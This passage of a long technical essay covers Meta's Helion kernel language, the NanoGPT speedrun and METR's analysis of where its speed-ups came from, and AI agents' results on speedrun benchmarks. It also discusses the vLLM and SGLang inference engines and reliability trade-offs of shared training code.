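Helion, Meta's kernel language, is one such tool and combines both of Hooker's remedies. It translates the programmer's description into Triton or TileIR, a format for Nvidia chips, and searches for a fast version before the program runs. When the PyTorch Foundation took over the project in April 2026, Meta's head of PyTorch engineering promised that developers could write one kernel and have it run fast everywhere. The announcement included no search times and no speed comparisons with hand-written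 kernels, although search time and kernel speed were the two things that had disappointed Barham and Isard.

These tools weaken the 2019 argument wherever the obstacle was a missing kernel. They help less with the limits of the chips, which get most of their arithmetic speed from circuits that only multiply matrices. The first version of Mamba, an alternative to attention that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, relied on a kernel they had written by hand and could make little use of those circuits. For Mamba-2, a year later, they wrote the new kernels in Triton, but they also changed the model to suit the chip, accepting a more restricted mathematical form so that most of its computation was matrix multiplication.

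## What happens when many people improve one training program?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Whoever beats the record publishes the new training program, and the next contestant starts from it. The contest gives a better idea than interviews can of how much faster research goes when people share code, because every improvement has a date, a measured time and published code.

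### One script and one target

In May 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used llm.c, his free training program, to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training the 124-million-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, challenged others to train an equally good model faster on the same chips. The contest's code descends from llm.c and from NanoGPT, an earlier Karpathy program after which the contest is named.

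To measure quality, contestants test the model on about 10.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The model doesn't train on these tokens. If it gives probability pₜ to the token that actually comes next at position t, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln pₜ.

The contest requires an average loss of 3.28 or less. A model at that target is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, since e^3.28 is about 27. An untrained model, which treats all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely, has a loss of about 10.8.

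Contestants may change almost anything, including the model's architecture, the kernels and the number of examples per step. They may not alter the stream of training or test text, or switch on certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of preparation. Two runs of the same script end with slightly different losses, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Otherwise they could run a script many times and submit the luckiest result.

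The code has a permissive MIT licence. Contestants submit their altered scripts with the logs, and a change that sets a record goes into the main version.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the contest's history in April 2026 and counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The time has fallen much further since then. The table lists selected records, and each speed-up includes the effect of all earlier changes.

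| Date | Latest change | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Karpathy's program | 45 min | 1 |
| June 2024 | Better step size and encoding of word positions | 31.4 min | 1.4 |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 24.9 min | 1.8 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention | 5.03 min | 8.9 |
| January 2025 | Several changes by six people | 2.99 min | 15 |
| March 2026 | The 77th record | 1.43 min | 31 |
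| By October 2026 | Less precise arithmetic, a smaller model and other changes | 39.9 s | 68 |
| October 2026 | A lookup table of word sequences | 6.7 s | 403 |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. More than two thirds of them cut the record time by less than 2 per cent. But the second-to-last cut it by 41 per cent, and the last, Brunborg's own entry, cut the remaining time by 83 per cent.

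Brunborg noticed that the CPUs in the contest machine were mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model. He used them to build a table, from 37 billion tokens of text, of the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with passages that recur word for word, such as the part of *Moby-Dick* in the test text. On such passages, a model's loss is between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and below 0.2 with them. A loss below 0.2 means that the model gives the right token a probability of more than 80 per cent on average. But Brunborg says most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

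Dozens of people had worked on the script for more than two years before anyone made this change, although two earlier records had used similar, smaller tables. When everyone starts from the current best version, trimming a second from its running time is easier than trying something that needs a different design.

The entry also shows how a contest can reward methods that suit its own rules. The rules limit the GPUs and fix the target loss, but they let the entry use idle CPUs to read far more text than the model trains on. A laboratory training a large model may gain much less from the same method, since large models already memorise more of their training text.

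### Where the first 31-fold gain came from

METR's analysis stops at March 2026, when the total speed-up was about 31x. With the help of an AI coding tool, a METR researcher sorted the records by where their main idea came from:

| Source of the idea | Speed-up | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: an existing technique, used directly | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | 3.0x | 32% |
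| Invented in the contest | 1.6x | 14% |

The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Because they multiply, adding them up would not divide the gain fairly, so the last column uses their logarithms, which do add up to the logarithm of the total. The share of imported ideas, for instance, is ln 6.7 / (ln 6.7 + ln 3.0 + ln 1.6), or about 55 per cent.

More than half of the progress therefore came from applying something that people outside the contest had already worked out and published. FlexAttention, the PyTorch tool that generates attention kernels from a line of mathematics, is the clearest case. Within months of its release, a contestant moved the script over to it and cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Contestants also set three records by installing a newer version of PyTorch. Together those upgrades made training about 13 per cent faster,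 with almost no work by the people who installed them. (Another upgrade made it slightly slower.)

Inventions became more common as the contest went on. Among the first 20 records, which brought the time down to three minutes, METR found only one invention, the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records were inventions. Muon's first record gave a speed-up of 1.26x, so the later inventions together gave roughly 1.3x out of a total of 2.1x since January 2025, which is also about a third of the later gain. Contestants seem to have started by applying published research, and to have needed more ideas of their own once they had used most of it.

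METR also rated how obvious each idea was. It called a change shallow if it required little more than adjusting a setting or adopting a library, and moderate if it took some expertise. Shallow and moderate changes together produced a gain of about 21x, which is 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs produced the remaining 1.5x.

### Shallow changes and systems engineering

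A shallow change is not always systems engineering, which means making the same calculation run faster. Before the model turns its scores into probabilities, the program replaces each score s with c·tanh(s/c), which keeps it between −c and c. In January 2025 a contestant lowered c from 30 to 15, and the record fell from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. METR rates this change as shallow, but it alters the model's mathematics so that the model learns more from each step, without making the chips work faster.

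Systems engineering can also take skill. Muon multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only half of it and can copy the rest. Ordinary matrix kernels don't do this, but a contestant wrote one that does, which saved about a second.

In an analysis that METR cites, Hans Gundlach estimated how many arithmetic operations each record-holding run used, to separate the gains from using fewer operations from the gains from running them faster. The number of operations fell almost as fast as the training time. Running them faster contributed only about a 1.1x speedup from 2024 to early 2026.

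Jordan's figures support this estimate. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 and the text the model needs from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. If each token takes about as many operations as before, faster execution explains only the remaining factor of 1.1.

Engineering mattered more in some periods than in others. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then began to fall again. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates how much time each of the later changes saved. The estimates add up to about 19 seconds for changes to the model and its training, and about 9 seconds for engineering changes.

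The overall factor was also small partly because the starting point was already good. Karpathy's program used fast attention kernels and combined many small operations into larger ones, so contestants started with years of engineering already done. Gundlach estimated that such improvements cut the cost of training by a little more than half between 2019 and 2024, though he warned that his price data were poor. Engineering also lets people train models that would otherwise not fit on the available chips, a benefit that a contest with one small model cannot measure.

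### How Muon reached large models

The most influential product of the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and his collaborators introduced in October 2024. An optimizer is the part of a training program that updates the parameters using the gradient the framework has computed. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, while Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together.

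Let G be the matrix of recent gradients for one part of the model. We can write G = USVᵀ, where the numbers in S, the singular values, give G's strength in each of several independent directions. A few directions are often so strong that the others have little effect. Muon therefore replaces G with something close to UVᵀ, which has about equal strength in all these directions.

Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon scales G down to get a matrix X and then repeats the following replacement five times:

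X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. For example, singular values of 0.99 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.71 after five rounds. The procedure consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, and Jordan puts the extra training time at less than 2 per cent. With this procedure, the model needs about a third less text to reach the same loss.

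METR classes Muon as an invention, but its basic iteration dates from 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using the iteration in an optimizer, and Bernstein sent Jordan's group a draft of their paper. The group then found good values for a, b and c by experiment, partly in an earlier speedrun on image recognition. The contest was a quick, public way to test whether the idea worked.

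Companies have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. This took more engineering because GPUs that train a model together usually divide the optimizer's work into equal slices, while Muon needs the gradient of an entire layer in one place. Nvidia added a version of Muon to Megatron, its open training software, that assigns whole layers to GPUs instead. In a test with 256 GPUs and the Kimi K2 model, each GPU did about 2 per cent less useful work per second with Muon than with AdamW. A slowdown that small is worth accepting if Muon also reduces the amount of training the model needs.

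Other speedrun methods may never spread in this way. Jordan agrees with critics that some of them, including the cap on scores, are unlikely to help large models. He offers one test of the rest. In October 2024 he applied the script as it then stood to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense after $233 of training, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Training the large model had become about 2.5 times cheaper, while training the small one had become about 3.5 times faster. Cost and speed are different measures, but much of the early gain seems to have carried over to a model twelve times the size. However, the largest models today are hundreds of times bigger still, and Jordan ran his test before most of the records were set.

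### How much work did it take?

In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that making the script 1 per cent faster takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had not clearly risen since January 2025, even though contestants had already made the easiest improvements.

At that rate, going from three minutes to 1.43 would have taken about 1,200 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person. The true figure could be much higher, because contestants publish the ideas that worked and nobody has counted the hours and chip time they spent on the ones that failed.

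A small company team could easily have put in 1,200 hours in private. No one has given such a team the same task without access to the public script, so the speedrun does not show how much faster the open approach was. But openness did bring in people whom a company would probably not have hired for the job. The person who made most of the improvements in the summer of 2025 did not work in AI, had studied language models in his free time for about six months, and knew hardly anyone in the field. The contest gave him quick, reliable feedback on whether an idea was good, which researchers at a laboratory get from their colleagues.

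### AI agents as contributors

The public history of records also makes a good test for AI agents, because it shows what people achieved from each starting point. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the script for one record and had to match the next record. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a short paper describing the improvement.

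*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* scores an agent by the fraction of the human speed-up it recovers. If the old record is t₁, the next human record is t₂ and the agent reaches t′, the score is (t₁ − t′)/(t₁ − t₂). In the FlexAttention task, for example, people cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, so an agent that reached 6.1 minutes would score about 0.5. The agents ran on models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and struggled even with detailed hints. The best recovered less than half of the human speed-up.

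Within months, agents were setting records too. METR found four between late 2025 and early 2026, from systems that four companies had built specially for such research. Each record also credits a human, and METR could not tell how much direction the agents had received. According to Brunborg's list, each of the four cut the time by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. METR rated none of them as deep, but most human entries from the same period were no deeper.

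One of the four agents, Dualverse AI's Station, also found a bug that people had missed for months. The compiled version of the script was ignoring window_size, the setting that controls how far back in the text the model's attention reaches, without giving an error message. Many skilled people had read, run and tuned this short script, and each new entry had passed the statistical test. The test catches changes that make the model worse, but an ignored setting leaves the loss unchanged.

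METR's July experiment gave six general-purpose agents far more computing power, with access to 32 H100 chips each. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, and METR compared their progress with what people would achieve for the same money. The apparent gains of the two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested the final scripts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people were the better investment above a certain budget, which was at most $3,000. That buys about 20 hours of human work at METR's rate. Experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up would reduce them without making the final script much faster.

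Agents depend heavily on what people have already shared. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a separate track of the contest, where contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code had lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, largely by combining methods that people had recently submitted. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, they made no progress. A critic quoted by Trendshift called the results overblown for this reason.

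The agents also rarely checked for new public submissions once a run had started. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods only because it stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it, after which it looked at the submissions again.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, all starting from 3,290 steps, when the best human submission stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Most models had similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version, and removed parts that no longer helped. None found a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned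 in training, so they could still draw on other people's work without internet access.

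## How does shared code shorten the path from research to deployment?

A speedrun entry is finished once the model reaches its target loss, but a company that wants to offer a new model to customers still needs an inference engine. The engine loads the weights, often hundreds of gigabytes, into the memory of one or more GPUs. It also needs code written for the model's architecture, because a weights file contains only numbers and not the program that combines them. It must then divide the remaining memory among users, answer many of them at once, and do all this on whatever chips the company owns.

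vLLM, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2023, does these jobs for anyone who installs it. Its first big improvement concerned memory.

### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, each attention layer uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. Engines keep these lists in a key-value cache in GPU memory because recomputing them for every new token would waste time.

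The cache is large. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Each key and each value consists of 5,120 numbers of 2 bytes, so one token takes up

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 = 819,200 bytes, or 800 KB.

A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest this model can handle, needs 1.6 GB of cache. On a 40 GB GPU, the weights take up 26 GB and leave about 12 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 15,700 tokens.

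Earlier engines could not know in advance how long an answer would be, so they reserved one continuous block of memory for each conversation, large enough for the longest possible text. If a GPU has room for only seven of these blocks and every conversation ends after 410 tokens, the seven conversations fill 18 per cent of the cache. In the engines that Kwon and colleagues tested, conversations filled between 20 and 38 per cent of the cache.

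Their solution, called paging, comes from operating systems. vLLM cuts the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives a conversation another block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their order. A conversation of 410 tokens takes 26 blocks, with six empty places in the last one. The GPU has room for 983 blocks, so it can now hold 37 conversations of this length instead of seven.

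Larger batches make the service cheaper because the GPU has to read all 26 GB of weights at every step, however many conversations it is serving. One reading can now produce 37 tokens, one for each conversation. However, fetching scattered blocks made the attention kernel 20 to 26 per cent slower, and paging helps little when memory isn't the limit, for example with short texts and plenty of memory.

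### Throughput in 2023 and 2026

In the 2023 tests, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier engines without making users wait longer. One of those engines, Orca, was not publicly available, so Kwon and colleagues had to write their own version for the comparison. *vLLM*, the original announcement by Kwon, Li and colleagues, reported up to 24 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library. With vLLM, LMSYS, a research group that ran a public chatbot website on GPUs provided by universities, halved the number of GPUs it needed for the same traffic.

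The first version of vLLM had only about 10,500 lines of code. It used PyTorch and Transformers to run the models and Nvidia's NCCL for communication between GPUs, and its attention kernel was adapted from one in Nvidia's open FasterTransformer. A small university group could therefore concentrate on memory management.

In September 2026, vLLM's developers (2026) reported 83,000 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. This figure isn't comparable with those from 2023, because the chips are much faster and the count includes tokens that were already in the cache. The test uses records of AI coding agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the engine has already processed more than 96 per cent of the text, leaving only about 3,300 new tokens per second.

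The 2023 design had made this kind of reuse possible by letting two requests that begin with the same text point to the same blocks. The engine copies a block only when one of the requests needs to change it.

### One change for every user

By default, vLLM processes prompts in the order they arrive, so a very long prompt can use up the engine's capacity for many steps while short requests wait behind it. vLLM has a setting that limits how many tokens of one prompt the engine processes per step. With a limit of 512, throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one type of Nvidia chip rose by up to 93 per cent, although the long request waited longer for its first token. Anyone who runs vLLM can get this benefit by adding one option to the launch command, while a company with a private engine would have to notice the problem and rewrite its scheduler. Some improvements also reach users of other open-source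 engines, which have adopted kernels from vLLM.

Existing code also makes the next model easier to support. DeepSeek V4 needs about 10 KB of cache per token, compared with 800 KB for the much smaller model from 2023. This is partly because it merges groups of tokens, at a ratio of 4 to 1 in some layers and 128 to 1 in others, so an engine has to keep track of incomplete groups.

vLLM's developers considered a separate store for these incomplete groups, but every other feature of the engine would then have needed extra code to deal with it. They treated the groups as a sliding window instead, a type of cache that keeps only the most recent tokens and that vLLM already supported. Reusing earlier prompts and moving a request between machines then worked through the existing mechanism. They also reused several fast kernels from their work on DeepSeek V3.2.

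### Support on release day

Engines now often run a new open-weight model on the day it comes out, but a new design takes more work. vLLM's developers (2026) report that the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran on vLLM without modification in August 2026 because it reused Qwen3.5's architecture. Two weeks later, Alibaba released a smaller model with a new attention design. SGLang, the other widely used open engine, supported it on release day after joint work with the Qwen team, Nvidia and AMD, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

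DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, and SGLang supported it on release day too. V4.1 Flash looks up short sequences of tokens in 189 GiB of tables, an idea related to the lookup table behind the latest speedrun record. It reads only a few rows at each step, so SGLang can keep the tables in the server's ordinary memory. In a test on four GPUs, this left room for 36 per cent more key-value cache at about the same speed, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026).

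SGLang could run DeepSeek V4 when the model launched in April 2026, but its developers probably didn't write all the code in a day. In *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), LMSYS thanked DeepSeek for its collaboration. Release-day support probably depends on early access to the model, so it is weak evidence of how fast outsiders could add a model on their own.

llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own computers, has been slower to support new models. vLLM could run Qwen3-Next on 11 September 2025, though vLLM's developers (2025) told users to install a nightly build, a version compiled automatically from the latest code. llama.cpp didn't support the model when it came out. It is written in C and C++ and doesn't use PyTorch, so its developers couldn't simply reuse PyTorch code. According to a summary of their discussion in the newsletter Weekly Project News, the model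 needed new GPU kernels and conversion scripts, which would probably take months of specialised work. The developers added support later.

People who didn't want to wait for llama.cpp to support DeepSeek V4 also used unofficial code. In early May 2026, Weekly Project News still listed that support as work in progress. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* offered model files that loaded only in one developer's fork, and *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* describes building llama.cpp from a proposed change the maintainers had not yet accepted.

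Support can also lag on particular chips. vLLM's first version for DeepSeek V4 mainly targeted Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while separate plug-ins supported Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. A user on Hugging Face with eight Nvidia workstation GPUs reported spending a full day compiling vLLM and getting 5 tokens per second. Another user reported a peak of 105 tokens per second with SGLang on four of the same GPUs.

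### From running to reliable

An engine that runs a model on the day of the model's release may still be slow or unstable. LMSYS tried to compare SGLang with another open engine at the launch of DeepSeek V4, but the other engine didn't finish prompts of more than 200,000 tokens in time. LMSYS acknowledged it might have missed the right settings. BestHub's *vLLM 0.20.1 Fixes Instability and Speed Issues for DeepSeek V4* reports that vLLM released a corrected version in less than two weeks.

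PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes the following two months of work on SGLang. Throughput at 40 tokens per second per user roughly doubled between the April and June versions when neither used speculative decoding. PyTorch claims a fivefold increase by comparing the June version with speculative decoding to the April version without it.

In speculative decoding, a small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks all the guesses at once. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a scaling error was corrupting this process. A one-line correction raised the acceptance rate in one run from 0.57 to 0.70. Suppose the extra part makes three guesses, and the full model accepts each one with probability p as long as it has accepted the ones before. A step then produces on average

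1 + p + p² + p³

tokens, so the correction would raise the average from 2.1 to 2.5. Everyone who installed the update got this gain, including people who had never noticed the error.

Improvements can arrive quickly after a release. Simpson reports that vLLM's throughput on the coding-agent test rose 5.3-fold, at a fixed speed per user, in the three weeks after V4.1 Flash came out. A company that waited those three weeks got the improvement without doing any of the work. Most of these figures come from the projects themselves, which compete for users.

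### DeepSeek's private engine and the cost of a fork

DeepSeek built its inference engine from an early fork of vLLM. In 2025 the company gave three reasons for not publishing the whole engine. It had changed the code so heavily to suit its own models that others would find it hard to use, the engine depended on internal systems such as DeepSeek's cluster management software, and the small research team had no time to maintain a large public project. DeepSeek chose instead to contribute reusable parts and improvements to existing projects.

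*How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (Goin, Shaw and colleagues, March 2025) set out plans to integrate DeepSeek's published code into vLLM. A year later, SGLang's support for DeepSeek V4 used DeepSeek's FlashMLA library for attention, DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication between GPUs. vLLM also used FlashMLA. Other developers could adopt these libraries one at a time, without also adopting DeepSeek's cluster software.

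Keeping a fork up to date takes ongoing work, which developers call "carrying patches" (Bertucio, Elizabeth and colleagues, *Navigating AI-assisted and agentic engineering in critical safety software*). vLLM changes particularly fast. In December 2025, its developers counted more than 950 code changes in the previous month. If 2 per cent of those clashed with a company's private changes, and each clash took half a day to resolve, the company would spend nearly ten working days a month resolving them. The adoption effort a, in the earlier formula for when sharing saves work, would then grow every month.

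A company can save this effort by ignoring upstream changes for a while, but merging then becomes harder. By the end of 2025, a year before the large deletion mentioned earlier, vLLM's developers had removed the last of the project's original engine code. A fix written for the new code may change code that an old fork doesn't have, so someone has to rewrite the fix.

A private engine can still be worth the effort for a company with enough GPUs. Simpson reports that vLLM generates text from V4.1 Flash at a speed within 6 per cent of DeepSeek's own engine. If DeepSeek's engine is 6 per cent faster, it saves a company with 10,000 GPUs around 600 of them, and a company with 16 GPUs about one.

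AI coding agents make it easier to write a custom version of a shared tool, but they may not make it much easier to maintain one. Bertucio and colleagues work with ROOST, an organisation that provides open-source tools for online safety. In two experiments, agents wrote simplified versions of ROOST's tools, using the originals as a reference. Both versions worked well as prototypes, but they differed so much from the originals, even in programming language, that their users could no longer easily rely on the main project for updates and help. Bertucio and colleagues also point out that writing the initial code is only a very small part of running such software successfully.

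### Permission and usefulness

Before an organisation uses a model for real work, it usually has to test the model on its own tasks, approve the software and connect it to its data. Shared code helps less with these steps. For example, the launch instructions for DeepSeek V4 on vLLM called for a special version of the engine and an option that allows code supplied with the model to run. A security department that permits only standard releases might reject both, even if an engineer could get the model running quickly.

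Suppose a hospital needs eight months to write its own engine, and six more to test the model, get privacy approval and connect it to patient records. A shared engine that takes two weeks to install cuts the total from fourteen months to six and a half. When a better model appears a year later, the engine is already installed and most of the delay comes from repeating the tests and approvals, so having the engine support the new model on release day saves the hospital very little time.

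The evidence on how long real deployments take is anecdotal. Umans' *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes a fast deployment. DeepSeek released the final version of the model on 31 July 2026, and Umans, which sells access to AI models, was trialling it within a day and selling it by 3 August. According to Helix's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained*, Helix had studied the newer model but not yet run it, because it was too large for the way Helix wanted to divide up its hardware. Both companies run models as their business, so they can skip much of what a hospital has to do. Organisations that took a year to deploy a model also have less reason to write about it.

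Running open weights on a shared engine lets an organisation choose when to repeat its tests. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that from 14 September its online service would answer all requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash. Customers who had tested V4 Pro for months had four days to check its replacement, while anyone who ran the published weights on vLLM or SGLang could keep the model they had already approved.

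## Does common code make engineering failures rarer or more widespread?

Every organisation that installs a shared engine also gets its faults. As in the earlier example of the shared data loader, failures can become rarer but hit many users at once. Which effect matters more depends on how much more reliable the shared code is than the code it replaces, and on how much more harm failures do when they happen to everyone together.

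### Twenty teams, one program or twenty

In a hypothetical example, twenty teams each write their own training code, and each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. Alternatively, all twenty use one program that more people have tested, with a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault.

| | Separate code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular team fails | 10% | 2% |
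| Expected number of failures | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one team fails | 88% | 2% |
| Chance that all twenty fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Expected square of the number of failures | 5.8 | 8 |

Each team is safer with the shared program, so sharing can be worse overall only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. In the last row, harm is the square of the number of failures, so twenty simultaneous failures count as 400 times as bad as one. By this measure separate code is better, and the shared program would need a fault probability below 1.45 per cent to beat it.

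Failures that hit many teams at once can be worse than the same number of scattered ones because teams often serve as each other's backup. Customers of a broken service can switch to a rival only if the rival still works, and researchers often notice a wrong result by comparing it with someone else's, which doesn't help if both results have the same error. But a fault that twenty teams share needs to be diagnosed and fixed only once.

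The example assumes that shared code has fewer serious faults and that separate programs fail independently. The evidence for the first assumption is mostly anecdotal, and there is good evidence against the second.

### Experience from public training runs

Shared projects also pass on knowledge of past failures. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model trained on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reduced the step size.

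BigScience, an international collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, kept a similar public record of BLOOM, a model of almost the same size. An earlier trial with 104 billion parameters had repeatedly become unstable, partly because its 16-bit number format covered too narrow a range. For BLOOM, the team switched to bfloat16, which has a wider range but less precision. The loss spiked only once, and the model soon recovered. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over and the program saved a checkpoint every three hours.

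BLOOM's training software combined shared code from Nvidia and Microsoft, which saved the team a lot of work. It also ran on PyTorch, and a bug in PyTorch's data loader and a lack of disk space caused stoppages of five to ten hours. The run went more smoothly than Meta's, but it used fewer than half as many GPUs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software helped.

Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook*, a free guide from 2025, describes a more expensive mistake. The company had trained SmolLM3 on about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens when the team noticed that it was doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The training code split each layer across several GPUs, and a bug had given each GPU the same random starting values. The team fixed the bug and started again, losing about a tenth of the planned training. Readers can check for the same bug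 before they start their own training.

These accounts make it plausible that sharing experience publicly lowers the risk of later projects. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared similar teams with and without access to such accounts.

### Hardware faults and software faults

In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It attributed 54 of the interruptions (13 per cent) to software bugs and about 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

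Shared code cannot stop a GPU from breaking, but it can reduce the amount of work lost. Suppose interruptions come every M minutes on average, saving a checkpoint pauses training for C minutes, and the program saves every τ minutes. An interruption destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

C/τ + τ/(2M).

The loss is smallest when τ = √(2CM), where it equals √(2C/M). In Meta's case, M was about 186 minutes. If saving took one minute, it would be best to save every 19 minutes, and the program would lose 10 per cent of the training time. If better software cut the pause to six seconds, the program could save every six minutes and lose only 3 per cent, even if the GPUs broke just as often. Both figures exclude restart time. Meta reported that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the time and that only three interruptions needed significant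 manual work.

This also makes the checkpointing code itself critical. If it saved unusable files, every broken GPU could cost days of training instead of minutes.

### The wrong average

Meta's count covers faults that stop a run, but other faults let the run continue and change what the model learns. One of these affected gradient accumulation, a method for training with batches too large for GPU memory. The program splits a batch into pieces, computes a gradient for each piece and adds the gradients before updating the parameters. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

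A language model's loss is an average over tokens. Suppose one piece contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another contains 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The loss for the batch should be

(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / (10 + 90) = 1.10.

Many training programs averaged the two means instead:

(2 + 1) / 2 = 1.50.

The gradient has the same error. Each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short pieces.

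*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) reports that one researcher noticed the gradient accumulation error in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who run Unsloth, a tool for adapting language models, call the error universal. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) says it affects most training frameworks.

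In Unsloth's tests, splitting the batch always raised the reported loss, but it can also lower it. If the short piece has a loss of 1 and the long piece a loss of 2, the correct average is 1.90, but the program reports 1.50. The proof in *Bugs in LLM Training* that the loss always rises depends on every text having the same total loss.

Daniel and Michael also measured how far the trained weights were from those of a run without splitting. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as they used more pieces, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. They didn't report whether the affected models gave worse answers, so the practical harm is unclear.

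The correction spread quickly but unevenly. Hugging Face shipped a first fix for its Transformers library in less than 24 hours, according to its *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). The faulty average was in the default loss functions of the individual models, so the developers corrected the most popular models first and asked for volunteers to help with the rest. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users who write their own loss function still need to include the total token count, because otherwise the library divides by the number of pieces.

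This error appeared in so many frameworks that it also counts against the assumption that separate programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Across a million test cases, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so twenty separate training programs may offer much less protection than the table suggests.

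### When two correct programs disagree

Some faults come from the way shared programs interact. In a 2024 talk published by AI Engineer, Daniel Han of Unsloth described models trained on examples that began with two start markers. The software that later ran these models inserted only one, and accuracy fell. Unsloth now removes the extra marker automatically.

A subtler mismatch appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to make high-scoring answers more likely. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients in a training framework. The usual method assumes that both programs give each token the same probability, but they use different kernels and round numbers differently, so the probabilities can differ.

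Suppose the training framework's probability for each token is 0.1 per cent lower than the engine's. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the framework's probability is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ (about 0.007) times the engine's, or about 150 times lower. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but they can still make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

Feng Yao and colleagues proposed a correction in August 2025. They multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by

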